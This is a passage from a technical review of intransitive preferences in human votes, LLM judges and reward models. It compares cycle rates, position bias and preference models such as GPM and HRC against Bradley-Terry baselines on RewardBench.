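If one voter had switched sides in either of the last two contests, that contest would have been tied. Such slim margins are weak evidence that the wider population of users has circular preferences. The only other group was a pair of models, and two models can form a group only if they tie.

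Even if the cycle is real, it would hardly matter to someone choosing a model, because it doesn't affect which model wins, just as a cycle among losing candidates doesn't affect who wins an election. The equilibrium for those three models gives GPT4All 83 percent of the weight and the other two about 8 percent each, but the equilibrium for all 20 models puts all the weight on GPT-4.

### Cycles between models and cycles between responses

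All these results combine votes on many prompts, whereas a reward model scores each response to a particular prompt. Pooling prompts can create a cycle that doesn't exist on any single prompt. This is the Condorcet paradox with types of prompt in place of types of annotator. Everyone might agree on one ranking of the models for coding, another for writing and a third for mathematics. Even if the pooled votes then formed a cycle, a reward model could score the responses to every prompt correctly.

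Pooling votes across prompts can also hide cycles. If on half the prompts model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three results are reversed on the other half, each pair of models ties overall. The small cyclic share in Arena votes therefore doesn't rule out strong cycles among responses to individual prompts.

Bakshi and colleagues similarly note that their own finding might not apply to reward models. Training data often compare two responses from the same language model, which are close relatives by their definition. In one set of human votes on summaries, such pairs had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect did not appear in the training portion alone.

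A few studies have collected several human judgments on several responses to one prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a dataset with 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, 25 ratings of each response, and about 12,500 judgments on pairs. If the pairwise judgments cover the same 50 prompts, each prompt has about 250 judgments for 105 possible pairs, or two or three per pair if they are spread evenly. If they are spread unevenly, many triples of responses will lack votes on at least one pair. The ratings may be more useful. If the same people rated all the responses to a prompt, researchers could convert each person's ratings into a ranking and look for majority cycles, as Barbaro and Kurella did with political surveys.

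*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) describes a smaller study whose design would allow testing each prompt for loops. The researchers arranged six answers to each of 20 prompts in a circle, and six people compared every answer with its two neighbors. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others and used the other five people's judgments as a standard for evaluating AI judges.

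This design can detect only a loop through all six answers, since no three answers were all compared with one another. With just five votes per pair, each answer would have to beat the next about two-thirds of the time, all the way around the circle, for a single prompt's total to differ clearly from zero.

A larger study is feasible. As calculated earlier, identifying a 60 percent majority with 95 percent reliability takes nearly 70 votes. Collecting 70 votes on every pair among 15 responses to each of 50 prompts would take 367,500 votes, about a fifth of the number that Bakshi and colleagues analyzed. The obstacle is that Arena spreads its votes across different prompts.

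Even this study could not detect cycles as rare as those in elections. If every majority were 60 percent and 5 percent of the observed majorities were wrong, nearly 5 percent of triples would appear cyclic by chance, far more than the 0.1 percent in Song's surveys. The study could detect cycles if they occurred in 10 percent of triples, a rate more likely to matter for training.

### How stable the votes are

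A cycle in the votes is also hard to interpret because people often change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

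If every changed answer was a switch from one response to the other, and every answer was equally likely to be an error, 68 percent agreement implies an error rate of 20 percent. By the noise formula from the laboratory experiments, someone with a consistent ranking would then produce a cycle in 16 percent of triples. The true error rate may be lower, because some people may have changed their answer to "about the same". Still, researchers would need to find cycles in considerably more than 16 percent of triples before concluding that annotators' preferences are circular.

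*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels don't express any preference. It examines PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries score chatbot responses. When the same person scored two very similar exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of cases. One person scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

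Scores can be less stable than comparisons, since someone may use the scale differently from one day to the next and still prefer the same response. But *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a weakness in comparisons too. The researcher secretly reversed people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the reversals. If people rarely notice such reversals, a single inconsistent choice among three is weak evidence of a circular preference.

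Random errors shrink a majority without reversing it, but the errors Ghafouri and colleagues found were not entirely random. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points lower on average. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. If comparisons behave similarly, a developer's choice of which annotators to trust could change which of two responses wins a majority, and could create or remove a cycle with slim margins.

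Xing shows that if annotators favor concise answers by the same amount in every comparison, the bias adds to those answers' scores and creates no cycle. The scores still fit the votes, though they may reflect something the developer does not want. A bias can create a cycle only if it varies with the pair, for instance when seeing two similar answers together makes annotators notice a detail they would otherwise miss. More votes would confirm such a cycle, but would not show whether people would still have those preferences if the responses were presented differently.

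Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on a variable choice as a weak preference, for example when someone picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts. They want developers to distinguish such preferences from answers given by people with no opinion, and from choices that change with the wording or order of the options. To do so, developers would have to ask the same people the same questions again, in a different order or with different wording.

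## Cycles in the judgments of AI models

Human votes are expensive, so developers often have an AI judge compare responses instead. Any cycles in the judge's judgments then enter the training signal, whether or not people share them. AI judges are also much easier to test than people, because a researcher can have one compare every pair of responses to the same prompt, in both orders and as many times as the budget allows.

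As with human data, the labels can contain a cycle only if the judge compares answers directly instead of rating each one separately.

### Cycles and ties

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. They used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed opponent. For each prompt, the judge compared three chatbots' answers two at a time. It saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four resulting probabilities that a given answer was better.

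Their hard measure is the share of prompts on which the three preferences contradict one another. They treat an average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie, so the measure also counts contradictions that involve ties. They also report results without this tie zone, which count only true cycles.

| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
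|---|---|---|---|---|
| First far ahead of second, second far ahead of third | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| First far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| First two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Most of the contradictions depend on ties. If a judge compares three answers in pairs and can call any pair a tie, there are 27 possible patterns. Fourteen of these contradict every ranking, even one that allows ties, but only two are cycles. In one of the other twelve, the judge rates A and B as equal, B and C as equal, and A as better than C. A judge that gives each answer a single score can produce this pattern, for example if A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0 and the judge only registers gaps larger than 1.5 points.

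Other measures mix cycles with ties too. *TrustJudge* (2025) also calls a triple circular when A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed. A judge can score badly on either measure without producing any cycles.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) says earlier research consistently found that intransitivity is common and worse in weaker judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo is indeed far more intransitive than GPT-4-Turbo when ties count. But the two judges have true cycles about equally often, on an average of 1.3 percent of prompts across the four rows.

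GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 cycles when the three chatbots were close in strength and only 2 when they were far apart. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may shift its criteria when comparing similar answers, as in rock-paper-scissors. Errors would produce the same pattern, because they are most likely when two answers are nearly equal. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are known to be very common in such cases. An error rate of 3 percent per comparison would be enough to explain the 2.86 percent, according to the noise formula from the laboratory experiments.

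The soft measure tests additivity. Suppose a judge gives A an 80 percent chance of being better than B, and B an 80 percent chance of being better than C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should then have a 94 percent chance of being better than C. For each of the three pairs, the soft measure calculates a standard distance between this kind of prediction and the judge's actual probability, then averages the three distances. A perfect fit would score zero. GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26. A judge can score high without having cycles.

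### Position bias

Many AI judges favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. This position bias can produce cycles even if the judge has no preference among the answers. Suppose a judge always picks whichever answer comes first. If it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, its verdicts form a cycle. If each pair appears in a random order, each verdict is effectively a coin flip, and a quarter of triples are cyclic on average.

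But if A is always shown before B and C, and B is always shown before C, the same judge produces a perfectly consistent ranking. Position bias can therefore create false consistency as well as false cycles. The usual remedy is to present each pair in both orders.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was so sensitive to order that swapping the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96 percent of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo was less sensitive. When comparing answers from the three similar chatbots, it picked the same winners in both orders on 217 prompts, only one of which produced a cycle. The other 22 cycles came from the 588 prompts on which order changed at least one verdict. Averaging over both orders, instead of showing each pair in one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44 percent.

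Reducing position bias does not always reduce cycles. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering, the number of prompts with stable winners rose from 217 to 301, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. All but one of the 47 still occurred on prompts where order mattered. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria without asking it to reason left the number of cycles at 23.

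In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) separated order effects from cycles more strictly. Four language models summarized 200 science articles from the *Guardian* at a fixed length, so that judges could not favor longer summaries. Four judges, one of which had also written summaries, then compared every pair in both orders. The researchers ran each judge twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them.

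Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge was biased toward the summary next to the article, so moving the article changed which position had the advantage.

With four summaries per article, Zarei and colleagues had 800 triples. They looked for cycles only in triples where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7 percent of these were cyclic, and four of the eight combinations had no cycles. If the judges had picked winners at random, a quarter of the triples that passed this filter would have been cyclic.

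The filter removed most of the data in the worst cases, leaving as few as 117 triples. Even with no cycles among 117 triples, the true rate of cycles could be about 2.5 percent. The filter also discards the closest comparisons, where a genuine cycle might be most likely. The result is good evidence that cycles are rare among a judge's stable preferences, but it is less informative about the weak ones.

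In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) kept the unstable pairs and treated them as ties. They had six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, compare school texts by readability and student essays by quality. None of the twelve combinations of judge and collection had a measurable rate of true cycles. The reported percentages imply only about 225 to 245 triples per combination, so a rate of 1 percent could have gone undetected for any one judge, but very unlikely for all of them.

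Contradictions involving ties were much more common. In 3.6 to 29.3 percent of triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. Judges whose verdicts depended more on presentation order tended to have more contradictions, with a correlation of 0.93. Brocai and Becker conclude that the contradictions largely measure the same indecision as position bias.

That inconsistency affected the rankings surprisingly little. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22 percent of the readability pairs, but scores fitted to its verdicts correlated at 0.68 with teachers' judgments. This was about the same as scores from the verdicts of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78 percent. Gemma's verdicts were more stable when the texts differed greatly, and those comparisons matter most for the ranking.

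### Rankings built from many comparisons

Cycles on individual prompts might still distort a ranking of chatbots. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against a fixed opponent, using each chatbot in turn as the opponent. Only 20 percent of the chatbots kept the same place in all 20 rankings.

They then held a round-robin, in which the judge compared every chatbot with every other one, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, the ranking's Spearman correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent, and its Kendall correlation rose from 82.1 to 86.3 percent. No three chatbots formed a cycle after averaging over all prompts and both orders, but one cycle appeared when they used only one randomly chosen verdict per comparison. In it, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat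 Qwen1.5-72B.

The remedy here was therefore to make more comparisons and give each chatbot a single score. If large cycles had remained after averaging, the scores could not have represented the results so well.

A ranking can also depend on the opponent for reasons unrelated to cycles. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) collected about 866,000 verdicts from five judges on 22 models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation between rankings against a single opponent and the full round-robin ranking ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the opponent. The strongest model, o3, was the worst opponent because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave almost no information about how the others compared. Mid-ranked opponents were more useful because their results varied more.

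### Higher rates for long answers

Jahan and colleagues report much higher cycle rates for AI judges comparing long answers: 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates do not measure cycles in the human preferences in their dataset.

They give no noise baseline, but the earlier formula gives one. If each judge had a consistent ranking and made independent errors, error rates of about 5, 14 and 19 percent would produce the same figures. These rates are plausible because, in the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, swapping two summaries changed the verdict far more often than that.

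The necessary error rates may be even lower. Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable when one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third then cannot complete a cycle. If they left such triples out of the total, cycles would make up a larger share of the rest. Error rates of about 3, 9 and 12 percent would then be enough, assuming the comparisons are in random order.

The researchers ran each comparison three times and took the majority verdict. This removes less noise than repetition did in Tversky's experiments, because the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. At that setting, a judge usually repeats its verdict, including any mistake caused by the order of the answers. Swapping the order lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about 2 percentage points and hardly changed GPT-4o's. Many more verdicts could have changed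 than these net figures suggest, since some may have become correct while others became wrong.

### One ranking or several

The cycles described so far could come from a single ranking plus errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether errors alone could explain the inconsistencies in language models' own choices in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items. The models chose which joke was funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair of items repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

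The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities. This condition holds whenever each item has one score and the choices differ from the scores only because of independent noise that is the same for every item. To find out how many violations chance would produce, they took these steps:

1. They calculated each item's Borda score.
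2. They fitted a curve that gives a higher probability of winning to an item with a larger lead in Borda score.
3. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of choices per pair.
4. They compared the average size of the violations in the simulations with the size in the real data.

The real violations were larger for nearly every model and task. The excess remained when the researchers analyzed each version of the instructions and each order separately, so position bias alone cannot explain it. The average excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car dilemmas.

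Some of these violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But strong transitivity can also fail without a cycle, and the test doesn't rule out a single ranking with more noise for some items than others. The model that Bertrand and colleagues fitted to chess players has a single ranking with noise that varies by player, and it can violate strong transitivity.

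Chawla and colleagues propose instead that cycles arise because a language model switches among several consistent rankings. These rankings play the role of the voters in the Condorcet paradox. They fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with some random guessing, and tested them on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixtures usually predicted these pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did, with the largest improvements on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

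However, the number of rankings does not match the size of the violations very well. The table gives the excess violation within a fixed order and set of instructions, and the effective number of rankings, which is lower when a few rankings account for most of the choices.

| Model and task | Excess violation, in percentage points | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, car dilemmas | 7.8 | 4.89 |
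| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 4.1 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, car dilemmas | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, city populations | 1.7 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, jokes | 1.2 | 2.00 |

In three of these cases, the choices violated strong transitivity by more than chance would allow, but the best mixture contained only one ranking, so switching between rankings can't explain the violations.

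The factual tasks also show that a second ranking need not represent a second set of values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but in DeepSeek-R1's main ranking of cities by population it came 41st out of 50. In two other rankings, which together made up 41 percent of the mixture, it came third. Chawla and colleagues call such results "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items.

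### Cycles in moral choices

Wasson and colleagues looked for cycles directly. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without extended reasoning. Each model compared violations of seven moral principles, which gives 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of scenarios and presented each set in two orders, for 60 tests across the five models. They took the probability of each choice from the model's output, which avoids the noise of sampling answers.

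In 36 of the 60 tests, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking. The other 24, or 40 percent, contained at least one cycle. This rate is not directly comparable with the rates for triples, because seven options form 35 triples and so give many more opportunities for a cycle. If all the choices fit a single ranking, reversing one of them creates a cycle unless the two options are neighbors in the ranking, as they are in 6 of the 21 pairs. If each choice had about a 3 percent chance of being reversed, roughly 40 percent of such tests would contain a cycle. If the choices were random, more than 99 percent would.

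Only 8 tests fitted a ranking with a probability of at least 90 percent for every choice, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

The researchers also tested whether any mixture of consistent rankings could explain the probabilities, which passed only 13 of the 60 tests. This counts against Chawla and colleagues' explanation, because every mixture they fitted belongs to the class that Wasson and colleagues tested. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and the mixture test is very strict when choices are nearly certain. If a model chooses A over B and B over C 99.9 percent of the time each, a mixture requires it to choose A over C at least 99.8 percent of the time. A rate of 99 percent would fail the test, although such choices are not badly inconsistent.

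Order had a large effect here too. Swapping the order of the scenarios changed the ranking, or the particular cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. One of Grok's rankings almost completely reversed. A judge that strongly favored the first or second scenario shown would produce such a reversal if the scenarios always appeared in the same relative order, so even a perfectly transitive set of choices can be an artifact of the order.

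Averaging each model's 12 sets of choices made four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture. Averaging over the two orders of a question removes an irrelevant influence on the answer, but averaging over different scenarios can hide real inconsistencies, as pooling prompts can with Arena votes.

### Whether stated values fit one utility function

A model's answers can conflict even when none of its choices form a cycle. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by giving six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, short descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. Each model then estimated, in dollars, what the person would pay for an option and how much the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

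Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay $300 for one flight and $350 for another. If both tickets have the same price, the second should have to become $50 more expensive to make the person indifferent between them. The researchers asked 300 such questions 15 times each and looked for the set of values that best fitted a model's average answers. They let each item have any value, so the result does not depend on assumptions about how people weigh price against features such as travel time.

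No model's answers were consistent overall. The typical error remaining after the best fit was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, so their larger errors may not mean that models handle hotel preferences less well.

The largest conflicts were between the two kinds of question. In 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, the difference between two separately stated values clearly disagreed with the model's direct estimate of that difference. In 2 to 12.5 percent, the two methods clearly favored opposite options. Direct estimates also disagreed with the sum of two smaller steps through an intermediate option, but less consistently across models, and these disagreements rarely reversed the choice.

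This tests additivity in dollars, and a model could fail it while ranking every option consistently. Even the reversals are conflicts between two ways of asking for a preference. A more flexible model of pairwise preferences would not resolve them, because a developer would still have to decide which question measures the preference better. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their results do not show whether the models are less consistent than humans.

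### Whether to preserve a judge's cycles in training

The strongest of these studies find inconsistencies that a single ranking with simple noise can't explain. These inconsistencies could still be systematic errors, and a cycle in an AI judge's preferences supports a Nash objective only if it reflects preferences that people have or would endorse.

Suppose a judge is asked which city has more people and picks Denver over Detroit, Detroit over Louisville, and Louisville over Denver. If these were the only options, a policy trained on the Nash objective without a penalty would divide its answers among all three. Yet one city has the largest population, and a better judge would identify it. A question of taste can't be checked against a census, but the cycle could still come from a similar mistake or from the wording of the question.

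Developers can remove some artifacts before choosing a training objective. If they show each pair in a random order, position bias adds noise to individual labels, but a preference model trained on many similar examples can average much of it out. Showing each pair in both orders is more direct. Zarei and colleagues also let their judges declare a tie and made them assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent.

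To test whether the remaining cycles match human preferences, researchers could start by collecting human votes only on the triples where a judge has a cycle after seeing both orders. GPT-4-Turbo had 23 such triples when comparing the three similar chatbots. Seventy votes on each pair, or 4,830 in total, would be enough to identify most majorities of 60 percent or more. If people had a clear favorite in most of those triples, the judge's cycles would be errors to correct.

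## Preference models that can represent cycles

A Nash objective can account for cycles only if its preference model can represent them. A Bradley-Terry model cannot, because it gives each response a single score. Researchers have therefore built general preference models that do not assume such a score. Several of these models do better than Bradley-Terry on benchmarks, but it is much less clear that they do so because they can represent cycles.

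### Classifiers that compare two responses directly

The simplest general preference model is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses together. Munos and colleagues used this kind of model, and for their summarization experiment they trained it to output 1 or 2 to indicate the better summary. The model judges each pair separately, so it can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

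This flexibility requires a lot of computation. To evaluate 100 responses to a prompt, a reward model runs 100 times, once per response. A pairwise classifier needs 4,950 runs to compare every pair, or 9,900 if it compares each pair in both orders.

Using both orders can matter a great deal because these classifiers have the same position bias as AI judges. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the responses moved one model's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 75.8 to 29.6 percent. The two figures average 52.7 percent, barely better than guessing. Developers usually shuffle the order during training, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the predictions still depend heavily on it.

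### Giving each response a vector

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, the General Preference embedding Model (GPM), runs once per response, like a reward model. Instead of one score, it produces a short list of numbers, called a vector. Simple arithmetic on two vectors then gives the log-odds that one response beats the other. If the vectors for A and B have two numbers each, $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$, the log-odds are

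$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the preference score, a property called skew-symmetry. If the model gives A a 70 percent chance of beating B, it must give B a 30 percent chance of beating A, so it cannot have position bias.

We can draw each vector as an arrow from the center of a circle. Zhang and colleagues set every arrow's length to 1, so only its direction matters, and the log-odds equal the sine of the angle from A counterclockwise to B. Each response beats those up to half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to those up to half a turn clockwise. Suppose three arrows point 120 degrees apart. Going around the circle, each response beats the next with probability

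$$\sigma(\sin 120^\circ) = \sigma(0.866) \approx 0.70,$$

which is a cycle.

A separate part of the network uses the prompt to set a multiplier for these log-odds. A multiplier of two would raise each win probability in the cycle to 85 percent, and a multiplier of zero would make every contest a tie. For longer vectors, the model splits the numbers into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in its own plane, and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with $2n$ numbers can represent any pattern of preferences among $n$ responses. Their experiments used vectors with two to eight numbers.

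Bradley-Terry is a special case. If a response with score $r$ has the vector $(r, 1)$, the formula gives $r_A - r_B$, the difference between the scores. All these arrows point into the upper half of the plane, so they cannot go all the way around the circle and no cycle can form. (With every arrow's length fixed at 1, a two-number GPM can only approximate this, by keeping the arrows close together and using a large multiplier.)

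GPM can also depart from Bradley-Terry without producing a cycle. If the arrows for A, B and C are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70 percent of the time. These preferences are transitive, but Bradley-Terry's additivity would require A to beat C 85 percent of the time.

The model that Bertrand and colleagues fitted to chess players has the same form. If a player with strength $u$ and consistency $v$ is given the vector $(vu, v)$, the formula gives the log-odds that player $i$ beats player $j$ as $v_i v_j(u_i - u_j)$. Two numbers per response are therefore enough to fit Xing's example exactly, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, the majority favorite. If GPM predicts preferences better than Bradley-Terry, the reason may be that it can fit these milder failures of additivity.

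### Fitting a winner above a cycle

Real preferences might combine an overall ranking by quality with a few cycles among similar responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a GPM with two numbers per response cannot represent even a simple case of this, where one response beats every member of a cycle.

A two-number GPM cannot correctly represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it. For a response to beat them all, their arrows must all lie within half a turn counterclockwise from its own. But if the arrows fit within half a turn, the model ranks those responses in order around the arc, so they do not form a cycle.

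Four numbers are enough to represent both the cycle and a winner. The cycle can occupy one plane, while in the other plane its members all point the same way and the winner points a quarter-turn clockwise from them. Huang and colleagues argue that, for any fixed vector length, some cycles leave no room for a winner. However, their proof fixes the cycle's arrows in advance and repeats the same circle in every plane. Drawing the cycle in only one plane would leave the other planes free for a winner. The proof therefore shows that training could produce an arrangement with no room for a winner, even though a better arrangement exists.

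Their own design, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), avoids the problem by adding an ordinary score to a GPM term:

$$s(A \succ B) = r_A - r_B + c(A, B).$$

Here $r$ is the score and $c$ is the GPM's log-odds. Suppose A, B and C have scores of zero and arrows 120 degrees apart, and a fourth response, D, has a score of 2 and the same arrow as A. With a multiplier of 1, D beats A 88 percent of the time, B 95 percent and C 76 percent, while A, B and C still form a cycle. D would beat each of them more than half the time wherever its arrow pointed, because its score is 2 higher and $c$ is never below −1.

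### Tests on artificial cycles

To test whether GPM can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets from UltraFeedback, in which an AI model rated responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that would form a cycle if the criterion changed between comparisons. For example, A might be rated more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more honest than A. They then labeled A as preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

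No annotator, human or AI, expressed these circular preferences. In the example, the honesty ratings alone rank the responses C, A, B, and a score can represent that ranking. The cycle appears only because the label for B and C is based on helpfulness instead.

The four datasets had 216 to 363 items each. Zhang and colleagues trained a GPM and a Bradley-Terry model on each dataset, starting from the same 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. GPM predicted every label correctly on all four datasets, while Bradley-Terry's accuracy was 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 percent.

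Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but three of the four are close to the maximum. In a cycle of three, any ranking gets at least one pair wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 66.7 percent. A ranking that goes the wrong way around the cycle gets only one pair right, so rankings chosen at random would average 50 percent. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for a balanced cycle are equal, so tiny differences determine which ranking the model produces.

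GPM's perfect accuracy shows that it can store cycles, as the mathematics implies. It is weaker evidence that the model would recognize a cycle on a new prompt, because Zhang and colleagues trained it for 50 passes through the data and tested it on the same dataset, though with different comparison pairs.

Huang and colleagues made the test harder by adding a fourth response that beat the other three on all the chosen criteria. Three of the six pairs then included this winner, and the other three formed the cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50 to about 75 percent as the models learned the winner, then approached 100 percent as they learned the cycle. HRC learned the winner faster than a four-number GPM and finished with higher accuracy. A two-number GPM failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. The labels again came from switching criteria, so this experiment also tests what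 the models can represent, not whether anyone has such preferences.

#### Two examples with supposedly fixed criteria

Zhang and colleagues also give two examples from UltraFeedback to argue that cycles can occur without a change of criteria. In one, the prompt asks for the history of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson. The three responses have these ratings:

| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
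|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

They suggest that A is preferable to B because A is more accurate, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because B describes the right institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. These evaluators are hypothetical, and the reason for the preference changes with each comparison.

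The ratings contain no cycle. C has the highest total, beats B on three of the four criteria, and beats A on two while losing on one. The ratings also contradict the first step, since B is rated higher than A on truthfulness. In the other example, about a school cooking competition, if we count the criteria each response wins, two responses tie and the third ranks below both.

### Tests on benchmarks

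RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, measures how often a model picks the response that the benchmark's designers labeled in advance as the better of two. RewardBench 2 is harder, and for most prompts the model must pick one correct response out of four.

Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both trained their models on versions of the public Skywork dataset, with about 80,000 comparisons. They started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the best vector length each team tried.

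| Benchmark and source | Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | 2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | 8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
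| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

GPM's largest advantage, 7.4 points with the small model, shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison. Most of the change came from the Bradley-Terry baseline, which rose by almost 5 points, while a two-number GPM rose only from 80.3 to 81.0 percent. Bradley-Terry's accuracy on chat questions rose from 67 to 82 percent. The original gain therefore seems to come more from a weak baseline than from GPM's ability to represent preferences that a single score cannot.

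On RewardBench 2, GPM and Bradley-Terry score almost the same, and HRC beats the better of the two by 1.23 points with the small model and 0.85 with the larger one. These differences are small for this benchmark, because some of its six categories have few questions and the standard error of each average is roughly 1.2 or 1.3 points. The difference between two models is less uncertain, because they answer the same questions, but small design changes moved the results by similar amounts. When Huang and colleagues removed the fixed arrow length from one 8-billion-parameter version of HRC, its average rose by 0.58 points.

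They emphasize the Ties category, where several answers are equally correct and a model should not strongly prefer any of them. With the larger base model, HRC scored 74.51 percent in this category, while Bradley-Terry and the best GPM both scored 73.53 percent. All the scores in the category are consistent with 102 questions, so HRC's lead amounts to one more correct answer. Ties also aren't evidence of cycles, since a reward model can represent a tie by giving two responses the same score.

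Pairwise classifiers improved on different questions. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2024) trained a pairwise classifier and a Bradley-Terry model on the same data and tested both on RewardBench.

| Base model | Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
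| Gemma 2B | Pairwise classifier | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bradley-Terry | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pairwise classifier | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

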